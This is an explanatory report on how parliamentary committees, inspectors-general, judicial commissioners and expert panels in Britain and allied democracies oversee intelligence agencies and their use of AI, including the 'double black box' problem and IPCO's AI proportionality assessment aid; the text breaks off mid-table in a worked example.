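# Parliamentary and Expert Review Bodies as Overseers of Security Technology and AI

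## Who reviews security technology, and with what powers

Democracies that run secret intelligence agencies usually have separate institutions to check them. A review body examines the conduct of agencies, or a technology, from outside those agencies and reports on it. Review bodies include committees of legislators, inspectors-general, expert panels and temporary commissions. They were first set up to examine whom the agencies spied on, under what law and at what cost. They now spend more of their time on technology, because the agencies work through interception systems, commercial cloud computing and artificial intelligence.

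A review body reads files, questions witnesses and writes reports. It rarely runs a system itself, and it has no say over what a company may sell. It is easy to confuse with other institutions that deal with the same technology. An operational agency, such as Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, collects intelligence or defends networks. A regulator has legal power over companies. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, can fine a telephone company that neglects its network security. A technical evaluator tests products. The UK government's AI Security Institute, for example, tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) for dangerous abilities.

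### Five types of review body

An intelligence committee is a group of legislators with legal access to secret information about intelligence agencies. Britain's is the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), which Parliament created in 1994 and strengthened with the *Justice and Security Act 2013*. Under that Act, it has nine members from both Houses, none of them ministers. The Prime Minister nominates them after consulting the Leader of the Opposition, each House appoints its own members, and the committee chooses its chair. The nominations give a Prime Minister influence over the committee but not full control. In July 2020 the government wanted Chris Grayling as chair, but Julian Lewis, another Conservative, voted for himself and won with Labour and Scottish National Party votes. The government expelled Lewis from the parliamentary party until December, according to the Institute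 for Government's *The Intelligence and Security Committee*, but he remained chair until 2024.

The statute lets the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) examine the spending, administration, policy and operations of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. A memorandum of understanding with the Prime Minister extends this to other parts of government, including Defence Intelligence and the National Cyber Force. The committee may examine a particular operation only if it and the Prime Minister agree that the operation is over and of significant national interest, if the Prime Minister asks it to, or if the agencies volunteer the information. In July 2025, after a former defence secretary played down its powers on the radio, the committee replied that it can require information on everything except current operations, and that it has often examined those too with ministers' agreement. Schedule 1 to the Act,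 however, lets a Secretary of State veto particular disclosures. Ministers can also provide information late. The committee set a deadline of 28 April 2022 for classified information about Lord Lebedev's appointment to the House of Lords and received it on 11 May.

Allied countries give their review bodies different powers. Australia's Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security (PJCIS) reviews the agencies' administration and spending, and does much of its work on security bills before Parliament passes them. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP) reports to the Prime Minister, who can direct it to remove sensitive material before the report goes to Parliament. The House and Senate intelligence committees in the United States have the strongest position, because the law requires the executive to keep them informed of current activities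 and they write the annual bill that authorises the agencies' budgets. An agency that ignores them may lose funding the next year.

An inspector-general is an independent official with legal power to inspect agencies' classified files and systems. Australia and New Zealand each have an Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security (IGIS). In Canada, an expert agency called the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) does similar work, as does the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), led by senior judges, in Britain. These officials are not politicians, stay in office through elections, and can examine individual cases, which legislators on a committee seldom have time to do. They also exchange views through the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council (FIORC).

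Select committees are the ordinary committees of a parliament. They take evidence in public, usually without access to secret material, and can investigate almost any subject a department handles. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, which draws members from both Houses, can require documents and examine witnesses (UK Parliament, 2026). Both kinds of committee took up the Ministry of Defence's data loss of February 2022, which exposed Afghans who had applied for relocation to Britain. The ISC opened an inquiry into the intelligence community's part in it. The Commons Defence Committee reported publicly in August 2026, calling the loss a "foreseeable systemic failure" and blaming "prolonged secrecy" for making matters worse (Civil Service World, *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find*, 2026).

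Standing technical panels supply knowledge that judges and legislators lack. IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, for example, is a small group of outside specialists. Temporary commissions have a fixed question and an end date. Some are large, such as the US National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018, and others consist of one person. David Anderson, a barrister and member of the House of Lords, began work in January 2023 on proposed changes to Britain's surveillance law and had three months to report. In *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, Anderson (2023) describes choosing a barrister and a technical consultant from IPCO's panel to help him. Both had high-level security clearance, and the team read classified documents in a secure room at MI5's headquarters. The Home Office set his questions, arranged his meetings with the agencies and checked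 his text for secrets. He reports that this check led to relatively minor changes and that he faced no pressure to alter his views.

Another weakness of a temporary commission is that it cannot check what happened to its advice after it closes. Sir John Saunders, who led the public inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, made some closed recommendations in June 2023 and suggested that the Intelligence and Security Committee monitor them. The committee declined. Its members argued that they could not report openly on what they found, which would frustrate the people who most wanted to see the recommendations carried out. They suggested that the Investigatory Powers Commissioner monitor the recommendations instead, or that the inquiry be reconvened.

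The table takes a British example of each type.

| Type and example | Who appoints it | Sees secret material? | Binds or recommends? | Who decides what is published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committee (ISC) | Each House, from the Prime Minister's nominees | Yes | Recommends | The Prime Minister can exclude matter after consulting the committee |
| Inspector-general or expert agency (IPCO) | The Prime Minister, on the advice of the Lord Chancellor and senior judges | Yes | Recommends; its judges can block a warrant | The Prime Minister can exclude matter after consulting the Commissioner |
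| Select committee (Commons Defence Committee) | The House of Commons, after elections inside the parties | Usually not | Recommends; can require papers and witnesses | The committee |
| Standing technical panel (Technology Advisory Panel) | The Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Yes, with clearance | Advises | It reports to the Commissioner |
| Temporary commission (Anderson's review) | The government; in other cases the legislature | Yes, with clearance | Recommends | The government, after a security check |

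The ISC normally only makes recommendations, but the Commons recently gave it the power to rule on one set of government documents. In February 2026 the House demanded the government's papers on Peter Mandelson, the former ambassador to Washington, and the government accepted an amendment that let the ISC decide whether ministers could withhold material on grounds of national security or international relations. The Intelligence and Security Committee (2026) announced that on 5 March it had considered one document and directed that the proposed redaction be made. The Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, Little (2026), wrote to the chair in November that more papers might need referral.

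### Approval before an operation, review after it

Most review happens after the event, but Britain also requires independent approval before the most intrusive surveillance, under an arrangement known as the double lock. The agency applies for a warrant, and a Secretary of State decides whether it is necessary and proportionate, meaning that the expected benefit justifies the intrusion on privacy. A Judicial Commissioner at IPCO, who is a current or former senior judge, then reviews the minister's conclusions on both points. The warrant takes effect only if both approve. If the judge refuses, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to decide, and that decision is final. In an urgent case, surveillance can start once the minister signs the warrant, but the judge must rule by the end of the third working day.

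The judge applies the principles a court uses in judicial review. Critics of the Investigatory Powers Act argued about what that meant while it was going through Parliament in 2016. On a narrow reading, the judge asks only whether a reasonable minister could have reached the decision, while on a wider reading the judge also closely examines the harm to privacy. Access to the communications of members of Parliament is subject to a "triple lock", which also requires the Prime Minister's approval. When Parliament amended the Act in 2024, the ISC secured tight limits on any loosening of that rule.

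Other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) have made different choices. In Canada the Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, must approve certain ministerial authorisations. In Australia the Attorney-General issues the domestic security service's warrants without a judge's approval, and the Inspector-General examines them later.

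Prior approval by a judge can stop an activity before it starts, but the judge sees only an application with the agency's forecast of what it will collect and why. Approval is also a weaker check when it covers a whole category. In 2023 Anderson considered a Home Office proposal for a lighter regime for some bulk personal datasets, which are large collections of information in which most of the people are of no interest to the agencies. The lighter regime would cover datasets whose subjects have little or no expectation of privacy. Anderson agreed, on condition that a Judicial Commissioner approve each dataset, or each class of dataset, for the lighter treatment. Once a judge has approved a class, the agency can add further datasets to it, and only later inspection will show whether they belonged there. The 2024 law adopted the idea, and the ISC won stronger monitoring of these category authorisations.

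Review afterwards can compare what an agency said with what it did, though by then the harm has happened. MI5 told courts that it had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying that a violent neo-Nazi, known as Agent X, was its informant. It took a BBC journalist's recording of an MI5 officer discussing the man to show that this was false. Sir John Goldring, then deputy Investigatory Powers Commissioner, investigated on the Prime Minister's orders and found "serious and systemic failures" at MI5, which accepted his findings without reservation, according to JNS's *Britain's MI5 security agency admits officers gave false evidence*. *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (Lawless, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Home Secretary promised "urgent action" to strengthen oversight of the service. The false statements were made to courts, not in a warrant application,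 but a judge considering a warrant relies on the agency's candour in the same way.

### One report from inquiry to response

The ISC's report on China shows how a secret finding becomes public. On 6 March 2019 the committee announced that its next inquiry would be on China. In April, while the government was considering the Chinese company Huawei's role in 5G networks, the committee moved that part of the inquiry to the front. It held its evidence sessions in private, and the report came after a general election and a change in the committee's membership.

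According to its website, the Intelligence and Security Committee first sends a draft report to the agencies to check facts and figures; they cannot change opinions or conclusions. It then sends the draft again so that they can ask for redactions, and for each one they must show what harm publication would do. The committee accepts or refuses each request. If an agency still believes that a refused passage would cause serious damage, its head must argue the case before the committee, and the two sides agree a text at that meeting. Asterisks mark every cut, and the committee explained in its *Annual Report 2013-2014* that the published report is otherwise the same as the classified one. The cuts can be tiny; the committee removed one word from a 2018 report of more than 300 pages on detention and rendition to meet an American security concern.

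The Prime Minister reviews the committee's reports last and has the final say on which secrets they can include. Under section 3 of the 2013 Act, the committee must leave out anything that the Prime Minister, after consulting it, considers prejudicial to the agencies' work, and must state whether it has left anything out on that ground. The Act sets no deadline for this decision. By convention the committee asks for an answer within ten working days, although in March 2025 it asked for one within ten calendar days for its report on Iran.

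The Intelligence and Security Committee sent its China report to the Prime Minister on 15 May 2023, with a reply due by 30 May. In notices on 31 May and 13 June, the committee said it had received no substantive reply. On 19 June it disclosed that the Cabinet Office had only "now" given the report to the Prime Minister's office. Confirmation came on 21 June, after 26 working days, and the committee published the report on 13 July, after the three weeks or so that proofs and printing usually take. The government's formal written response to the report's 78 conclusions and recommendations came on 14 September, 63 days after publication. Julian Lewis welcomed a "substantial attempt" at an answer but objected to the repeated suggestion that the findings were out of date. He said the committee had tracked developments until two months before publication, which was easy given the "glacial pace"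 of the government's China policy.

Even so, the China report fared better than some. A report can stall at every stage:

- Before the inquiry, when there is no committee. Members lose their posts when Parliament dissolves, and the Prime Minister must nominate new ones. After the dissolution of 30 May 2024, Parliament had no ISC until 16 December.
- During the checks, when agencies are slow. The government's late returns had already held up the annual report for 2019–2021 by six months when it went to the Prime Minister. A report on lethal drone strikes went to the government in December 2016 and came back with suggested redactions four months later, days before the Prime Minister announced an election, according to Democratic Audit's *The government's handling of the Intelligence and Security Committee's detainee reports* (2018). An earlier report, on guidance to officers who interrogate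 detainees, got caught by the 2010 election and never appeared.
- At the Prime Minister's desk.
- After publication, when the response is due.

The Russia report is the best-known example of a report delayed while awaiting the Prime Minister's clearance. The committee sent it to him on 17 October 2019. In a Commons exchange reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a website of parliamentary records, a Labour member said that the security services and the Cabinet Office had already cleared it, and the minister replied that a sensitive report of 50 pages needed careful consideration. Parliament then rose for an election. The government later said, correctly, that the Prime Minister had approved the text and that publication was up to the committee, but no one could publish it until a new committee was formed. The new committee published it in July 2020, nine months after its predecessor had submitted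 it. The New World's *Intelligence committee hits back at No 10 over Russia report delay claims* reports that one member, Kevan Jones, who now chairs the ISC as Lord Beamish, called the claim that the Prime Minister had needed six weeks "categorically not true". According to the Institute for Government, the delay seems to have been over the report's conclusions, not over secrets. The Act gives the Prime Minister no power to block conclusions, but it sets no deadline, so failing to respond before an election has much the same effect.

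The committee's website describes the government's 60-day limit for responding to its reports as a requirement, but the memorandum commits the government only to "aim to respond substantively" in that time. When the government missed this limit for a report on extreme right-wing terrorism, the committee could do little but publish a notice, which it did 114 days after the report came out.

Some reports never go through this sequence in public. A closed report goes to the government in full but is not published, and section 3(7) of the Act allows one for matter that the Prime Minister could have excluded. Starmer (2026) told Parliament in a written statement that he had received the ISC's closed report on cloud technologies on 5 January and that the government had sent a closed response on 6 March, 60 days later. He did not disclose in the statement what the committee found or what the government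 agreed to do.

Review bodies depend on funding as well as procedure. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Press Notice* on its annual report for 2023–2025 reports that ministers had settled on 15.1 full-time posts and £1.84 million a year for the committee, but that by 2024/25 the Cabinet Office had cut this to 9 posts and £1.425 million. By then, the organisations the committee reviews were spending £3 billion a year more than in 2014. The Cabinet Office controls the committee's staff and budget, even though the committee oversees parts of the Cabinet Office. The committee says it was at times unable to perform its statutory functions. It is an interested party, but its figures are specific, and ministers have since granted extra staff.

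### The limit at the company's door

All these legal powers cover government bodies. The ISC may examine the three agencies and other activities "of Her Majesty's Government" listed in the memorandum. IPCO oversees the public authorities that use surveillance powers, and a Commons select committee follows a department's spending, administration and policy. None of them has a standing right to enter a private AI developer and read its files, as an inspector-general can at an intelligence agency. If the agency has bought the developer's system, the inspector can see the contract, documentation and records of use that the agency holds, but may not be able to see what the company didn't share, such as its training data or internal test results.

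Outside companies usually appear before review bodies by invitation. The next step is a summons, and its force depends on the country. British select committees can formally demand documents and witnesses, but the sanction for refusing is contempt of the House, and the Commons last fined anyone in 1666. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, turned down repeated requests to appear before a Commons committee and sent other executives instead. A US congressional subpoena is stronger because defying one can be a crime, though Congress must first vote to pursue the case and prosecutors must take it up.

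The remaining routes are publicity and law-making, and both depend on others to act. In November 2026, eight days before a major vote on a cyber security bill, the National Resilience Committee of the House of Lords called the government complacent about cyberattacks from hostile states and urged ministers to "widen the scope of cyber security regulation", according to *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026). That advice will bind companies only if ministers accept it, Parliament legislates and a regulator enforces the law. Telephone and internet companies are a partial exception, because British law already lets ministers order them to retain communications data if a Judicial Commissioner agrees. No comparable order exists for developers of frontier models.

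The ISC has complained for four years that the memorandum has not kept up as departments set up new security teams, and that the select committees responsible for those teams are "not equipped to scrutinise their work fully". The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British state, belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is not on the ISC's list of organisations. The committee holds that its remit covers all of the government's intelligence and security activities, listed or not, but it has no settled right to examine the institute until the Prime Minister agrees to change the memorandum.

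## Why secret technology is hard to oversee, and how a report could still matter

### The double black box

A review body could have every legal power it wanted and still struggle with AI, because an agency's files do not show why a model produced a particular output. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former deputy legal adviser at the US National Security Council, calls this problem a double black box. Deeks (2025), in *The Double Black Box*, argues in roughly four steps:

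1. Democratic control of an agency requires someone outside it who can check whether it acts lawfully and competently, make it justify its decisions, and hold officials to account for the bad ones.
2. Secrecy hides the agency's conduct from the public, and from most officials too, since each sees only the programmes he or she needs to know about. This is the outer box.
3. A machine-learning model turns input into output through a vast number of numerical settings. Even its designers can seldom point to the ones that made it pick out one man in drone footage and ignore another. This is the inner box.
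4. When an agency uses such a model in secret work, an overseer with clearance to open the outer box finds the inner one still shut.

Suppose a committee hears that a strike hit the wrong building. Without clearance, it may never learn that software chose the target. Even if it has clearance and asks why the software chose that building, the official can give the software's error rate but can't explain the choice.

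Patel (2025), co-director of the liberty and national security programme at the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, reviewed the book in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*. By her account, Deeks expects the ordinary checks to fail. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not know that an intelligence report came from an AI tool, or what made a weapon fail, so they may not know which incidents to investigate.

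Rules also change when programmers turn them into code. In a podcast about the book, also called *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja 2025), Deeks describes an experiment in which Lisa Shay and colleagues asked 52 programmers to write software that would detect speeding in real driving data. One group had to follow the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third worked from detailed specifications. The three groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets to the same drivers, because the programmers had to settle questions that the speed limit leaves open, such as whether three seconds over it counts. These programs were ordinary code that people can read line by line, so a reviewer who checks only the written policy behind a system would miss such choices even without the inner box.

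Deeks's main remedy is a statute modelled on the American law of covert action. The president would have to personally approve the riskiest uses of AI, on the advice of several agencies and their lawyers, and notify Congress. She also proposes a joint congressional committee on AI, an independent expert board with access to secrets, a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, and much fuller public explanations from the military. Allies could be a further check, because they often have access to American secrets and can withhold cooperation.

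Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, objected in the podcast that these measures open only the outer box. Deeks largely conceded this, but she thinks Congress can reach the inner box indirectly. If members always ask what explanation a system gave for its choice, officials have a reason to obtain systems that give one. Congress can also withhold funding until a system reaches a set level of accuracy. Rozenshtein also objected that people are opaque too and often invent reasons for what they did. Deeks answered that a committee can keep questioning a cabinet secretary until it finds out whether the account is consistent, which is harder with a model whose stated explanation may itself be made up.

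Both views have merit, depending on what the overseer wants to know. Error rates on well-chosen test cases are good evidence of competence, whether a person or a machine made the decisions. They are much weaker evidence that a particular decision was lawful when the law requires reasons for it. The opacity of the AI system itself (the inner box) therefore interferes more with justifying decisions than with measuring performance.

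Patel's more practical criticism is that covert-action and war-powers laws assume separate events that a president can report one at a time, whereas an AI system may run continuously in the background and produce a stream of small judgments. Someone would have to define which of those judgments Congress needs to hear about. She also doubts that legislators and their staff have the expertise to evaluate what they would receive. Both she and Deeks recognize that Congress may not want to scrutinize these systems, since members of both parties agree on the need to beat China.

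### Police patrols and fire alarms

Overseers also have to decide where to look. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two methods. In police-patrol oversight, legislators look for violations through routine inspections, and the prospect of inspection discourages some violations. In fire-alarm oversight, legislators act when a citizen, interest group, whistleblower or journalist complains. McCubbins and Schwartz drew the distinction to defend Congress. As Bawn restates it in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, a legislature that seldom inspects may still be in control, because the fear of an alarm deters some misconduct. But Bawn adds that the people who sound alarms are affected by the agency's decisions and so have interests of their own.

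An alarm works only if somebody outside the agency notices the fault and can safely report it. *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* (Grossman and Simon, 2008) explains why secret agencies fail on both counts. Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, pointed out in an interview for the paper that journalists exposed the bad conditions at the Walter Reed military hospital. Hardly any journalists, academics or interest groups can watch an intelligence agency this way. Insiders can see more, but they risk their careers if they talk, so the alarm can come very late. President Bush authorised warrantless surveillance by the National Security Agency in October 2001, according to E-International Relations, and the *New York Times* revealed it in December 2005. A journalist also happened to be able to raise the alarm about MI5's false statements on Agent X, which a BBC recording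 exposed.

Besides secrecy, a lack of outside attention can hinder oversight. Seifter (2018) found that American state agencies often lack outside scrutiny because watchdog groups follow them less closely than they follow federal agencies and because the local press has shrunk.

The theory predicts that overseers will hear about AI failures that leave a visible victim or trace, such as a leak of personal data or the bombing of a village. They will hear little about a ranking tool that leaves a dangerous person off a list or moves an innocent person's file to the top of it. The innocent person doesn't know the list exists, and the analyst who sees the tool's output may be unable to tell that it is wrong, so a potential whistleblower has nothing to report. An absence of complaints about an agency's AI is therefore very weak evidence that the AI works. The theory also predicts that inspectors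 with access and technical skill should find faults that nobody had complained about. If their findings on AI only repeat what whistleblowers and the press had already reported, the theory is wrong about this technology.

### The argument that oversight mainly reassures

Oversight by routine patrol depends on inspectors who know what to look for, and sceptics doubt that legislators do. They argue that overseers get their facts from the agency, have too few staff to check them, and win no votes for the effort. Meanwhile, ministers can tell the public that a committee is watching. On this view, oversight mainly produces public confidence, whether or not the agencies deserve it.

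Most of the evidence that legislators are weak overseers comes from the political scientist Amy Zegart. *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* attributes the problem more to Congress itself than to executive secrecy. Nearly all of the more than eighty officials, legislators and staff she interviewed thought that oversight was bad and getting worse. She counted 23 hearings by the House Intelligence Committee in 2005, including secret ones, and 104 by the Foreign Affairs Committee. Only two of the 535 members of the Congress elected in 2008 had ever worked in an intelligence agency. The House makes members leave its intelligence committee after four terms, a limit it applies to almost no other committee. The Senate Intelligence Committee's staff fell from 40 in 1977 to 34 in 2007, while the staff of the Armed Services Committee grew by 59 per cent.

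She traces this to elections. Farm-state senators learn about farming because their voters reward them for it, but intelligence has no such constituency, and members can't tell their voters about their intelligence work.

Even Congress's power over money is weaker than it looks. The intelligence committees only authorise spending. Separate appropriations committees provide the money, and agencies that dislike the intelligence committees' decisions appeal to them. The Senate Intelligence Committee voted twice to end a satellite programme whose cost had reportedly grown from $5 billion to $9.5 billion, but the appropriators kept funding it.

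Overseers' dependence on the agency for facts is the hardest weakness to measure, though they do describe it. Grossman and Simon report that Mike DeWine, a former member of the Senate committee, said of intelligence officials that "you have to ask the right questions". With AI, a member would have to know that a model exists before asking how often it is wrong.

Zegart does not go as far as claiming that oversight *mainly reassures*, and none of this shows that it does. Her interviews give the claim some support, since intelligence officials stressed Congress's role in informing the public about the value of their agencies, while legislators and their staff stressed compliance with the law. The electoral part of the argument does not apply to inspectors-general, but the point about staff does apply to Britain, as the cuts to the ISC's posts show.

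Zegart herself offers the best reply to the sceptics. Some intelligence officials speak of "the threat of the green felt table", meaning the chance that a decision will one day bring them before a congressional hearing. If an official drops a plan for that reason, there is no hearing to count, and outsiders see no sign that oversight worked.

Nedal and Schramm (2025), in *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress*, tried to detect this effect. They used software to estimate what share of each year's speeches on the floor of Congress concerned intelligence oversight, based on about 1.8 million speeches from 1945 to 1991. They compared that share with a list of the covert operations to change foreign governments that the United States began between 1947 and 1989. When attention was high (90th percentile), the estimated probability of a new operation against a given country was less than a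 third of the probability when attention was low (10th percentile). Whether the president's opponents controlled Congress made no significant difference.

Nedal and Schramm do not draw strong causal conclusions from the statistics alone, and turn to declassified records for those. In the records on Angola in the mid-1970s, they find that White House officials saw congressional attention as a real obstacle even before Congress passed any law on Angola. They also find that officials tried to evade that attention. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration defied Congress's rules by going ahead in Central America.

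The study is good evidence that anticipation of scrutiny can restrain a secret agency, but it applies only partly to AI. It measured public speeches, and a closed report prompts few speeches. Publicity can also ruin covert regime change, which depends on deniability, whereas a translation or file-ranking tool still works after a newspaper has described it.

### Six routes to influence

If a review body can't give orders, its report can have an effect only by influencing someone else's decision. The table lists six ways this could happen and the observations that would count for or against each.

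| Route | What has to happen | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New information for legislators | Members learn something from the report and act on it | They cite a fact that was not public before, and a bill changes | Members already knew the fact, or learned it and voted as planned |
| Formal duty to reply | The government has to take a position and then keep to it | The reply contains a new, dated commitment, and the department meets it | The reply restates existing policy, or promises lapse unnoticed |
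| Embarrassment | Publicity makes it costly to carry on | The agency reverses course after press coverage, and similar faults that got no coverage persist | Coverage fades and the practice continues |
| Ready-made legal text | Drafters copy the report's wording | A statute reproduces language that first appeared in the report | The government had already drafted the same language, or no law follows |
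| Signals to companies and investors | Firms expect a rule or a lost contract and move early | A firm changes its product, supplier or policy before any law binds it, and its records or statements cite the report | Firms wait for the law, or had begun the change earlier |
| Changed behaviour in advance | Officials expect a review and alter their plans | Internal papers show them dropping or fixing something for that reason | Inspectors return and find the same faults |

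In every row, timing is the main pitfall. An agency may accept a recommendation because it had already decided to do the same thing, so a report can have most of its recommendations adopted without having influenced anything. A dated statement of the government's position from before the report helps to check for this. Information can also arrive too late to matter. Spaulding (2008) points out that when Congress rewrote surveillance law in 2008, it ordered inspectors-general to spend the following year finding out what the surveillance had been. Senator Arlen Specter complained that his colleagues were "buying a pig in a poke".

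Closed reports can't embarrass anyone in public or warn investors, and outsiders can't trace their wording into a statute. They can still inform cleared legislators, prompt a private reply and make officials more careful. Grossman and Simon consider private shaming in closed hearings a powerful deterrent. But the public usually cannot see these effects, as with the ISC's closed report on cloud technologies.

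Until a legislature acts, a report can influence a private AI developer only through the developer's reputation, customers or investors. Patel notes, however, that Deeks's book describes two cases in which public opposition to an AI project made a government agency change its plans. Patel doubts that AI companies will restrain agencies, since the companies are urging governments to adopt more AI.

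A report may matter most by leading agencies to change their behaviour before they are reviewed, but this effect takes the longest to prove. Nedal and Schramm could read the Ford administration's deliberations on Angola because the government has since declassified them. Similar records about today's AI systems may stay secret for decades. Until they are released, repeat inspections are the best substitute, provided that inspectors test the system as well as its paperwork. Otherwise, an agency that expects to be asked for explanations can buy a tool that writes plausible ones.

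## How reviewers assess an AI system used for surveillance

The judges who approve British surveillance warrants are lawyers, and the inspectors who later check the agencies may not know the software in detail. Parliament therefore provided for a Technology Advisory Panel in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The panel advises the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, his judges and ministers on the impact of changing technology and on ways to use surveillance powers while interfering less with privacy.

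In 2025 the panel had six members, three academics and three people with backgrounds in the defence industry or the intelligence services. Its chair is Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow. According to Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers*, members split their time about equally between advising the judges, joining inspections and following new technology. During an inspection, a member can help the inspector phrase a question or understand the answer. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists visits that year to MI5, MI6, GCHQ, the National Crime Agency and two police forces.

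The panel's advice is not binding, and IPCO (2025) states that it "cannot constrain any decision of the Judicial Commissioners". The Commissioner decides whether to ask for it. Computer Weekly reports that in January 2025 he approved an order that led Apple to withdraw an encrypted storage service from the UK, and the magazine understands that he did not consult the panel first. IPCO will neither confirm nor deny that the order exists.

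### From measuring intrusion to asking questions

The panel's members at first hoped to measure intrusion. Calder wanted to know, for example, how to compare a few people's data over a long period with similar data over a short one, and thought "we can quantify this". In 2018 the panel held a conference on the subject with academics and privacy campaigners. She now doubts that anyone will ever have a numerical measure, because too much depends on context.

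The *Proportionality Guidelines* (2022) of IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel list the factors a decision-maker should weigh and star those that usually count for more. The starred factors include the gravity and urgency of the threat, how much the data adds to what investigators already hold, the amount of data, its sensitivity, and whether people or machines inspect it. The panel also drew curves to show how one factor changes with another. If an agency records the day and month of birth of everyone who enters a building, it soon has every possible date, and collecting more adds almost nothing. The value of information about a suspect's contacts, however, may grow faster and faster as more is collected.

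The next version came from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023), in *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, started from the four questions that British courts ask when a public body limits a right such as privacy:

1. Is the objective important enough to justify limiting the right?
2. Does the measure have a rational connection to the objective?
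3. Could a less intrusive measure achieve it?
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual and the community?

Their framework mainly helps with the last two questions. It consists of prompts about datasets, results, human inspection, tool design, data management, and timelines and resources. They drew on interviews and focus groups with 14 people, mostly officials and lawyers, who disagreed about the use of numbers. One lawyer thought that percentages might help an agency explain its case to a judge. Others feared "false confidence", especially in borderline cases. The sample was small, as they acknowledge, and few participants came from outside government. Calder was chairing the panel when she co-wrote the framework, so the panel's later use of it is not an independent endorsement.

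### The aid, stage by stage

The *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025) of IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel rearranges this material to follow the life of an AI model. It is meant to establish whether a model is the right tool for the job. It has 26 questions in four stages, then nine more for an overall judgement. The panel stresses that the questions have no correct answers and that the aid is neither the legal test nor IPCO policy.

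At the concept stage, before anyone builds the model, reviewers ask whether the capability is new, a large increase in scale or a small improvement on an old one. They ask why AI suits the task better than another automated method. A model that learns from old cases will work only if new ones resemble them, so reviewers ask "why is the past a good predictor of future behaviour". They also ask about the effects of false positives (irrelevant material that the model flags) and false negatives (relevant material that it misses), and whether the tool suits urgent cases. They ask which biases are unavoidable, who may change the model's settings, and how often developers must retrain and retest it. They also ask whether greater intrusion during training could reduce intrusion in operation, which may be a reason to collect more data.

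Most of the 11 questions about development concern data. Reviewers ask how sensitive the data is, including what someone could infer from it, and whether developers could use less. They also ask whether the training, test and live data match in their level of detail and their biases, who vouches for where the data came from, and how good the labels people attached to it are. Testers should be able to justify the statistical measures they chose. If the agency buys data or a ready-made model, reviewers ask what assurances the supplier gave, and whether further training on the agency's own material could leak that material to the supplier. The panel expects to find the answers in the warrant papers and the model card, a document in which developers record how they trained and tested a model.

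During operation, reviewers again start by weighing errors against urgency, because the same model may suit one investigation and not another. They ask whether staff can understand the results and act on them, whether they can keep up with the volume, and whether the agency can halt the process partway to avoid producing results it doesn't need. They also ask whether the procedures would stand up as evidence.

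The last stage is exploitation, when the agency uses the results. Reviewers ask who receives the results and whether those people understand the model's limits. They also ask whether a person checks the results before they enter another model, this model's retraining data or a dataset that guides future collection. If a wrongly flagged message puts the sender's phone number on a collection list, the agency collects more data about an innocent person. Reviewers also ask how staff report harm that the results have caused.

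### What inspectors look for

A month before the panel published the aid, IPCO (2025) announced a "scope of interest" in AI, which defines the systems its inspectors want to know about. A system counts as AI if, for example, it operates autonomously, adapts to new information, or generates text, images or predictions. Ordinary office software with an AI feature counts too. IPCO is interested when an authority uses such a system to prepare an application for surveillance powers, carry out the surveillance, analyse the data, or manage how the data is kept, shared or deleted. Its two main concerns are that AI may increase the number of people an agency can investigate and may change how far an investigation intrudes on its targets and on bystanders.

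Inspectors use the scope to start conversations about AI. In an ordinary inspection, according to IPCO's *Carrying out an inspection*, they visit the authority or view its records remotely, read applications and authorisations, and interview staff. They now also ask where AI is involved, so that IPCO can identify the cases that fall within its oversight. The answers show them which systems are in use, but not how well those systems work. IPCO promised an update in its report for 2025, which was not yet on its list of annual reports in August 2026.

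### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an agency has 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are relevant to an investigation. A classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, flags 90 per cent of the relevant messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Analysts therefore receive 90 relevant messages and 9,999 irrelevant ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the messages they receive are relevant.

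| | 1% of irrelevant messages flagged | 0.1% of irrelevant messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant messages found | 90 | 90 |
| Relevant messages missed | 10 | 10 |
| Irrelevant messages flagged | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| Total for analysts to read | 10,089 | about 1,090 |
| Share of flagged messages that are relevant | 0.9% | 8.3% |

Most flags are wrong because irrelevant messages outnumber relevant ones by almost 10,000 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false flags. For half of the flagged messages to be relevant, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one in 11,000 irrelevant messages. The agency could truthfully describe the first version as 99 per cent accurate, since it sorts about 990,000 of the million messages correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would be 99.99 per cent accurate.

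With these figures, a reviewer can answer some of the panel's questions and not others.

| Question from the aid, in short | What the reviewer learns from the figures | What the reviewer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Can people inspect the results? | At a minute per message, reading takes 168 hours or 18 | Whether the agency has the staff, and whether they stay alert |
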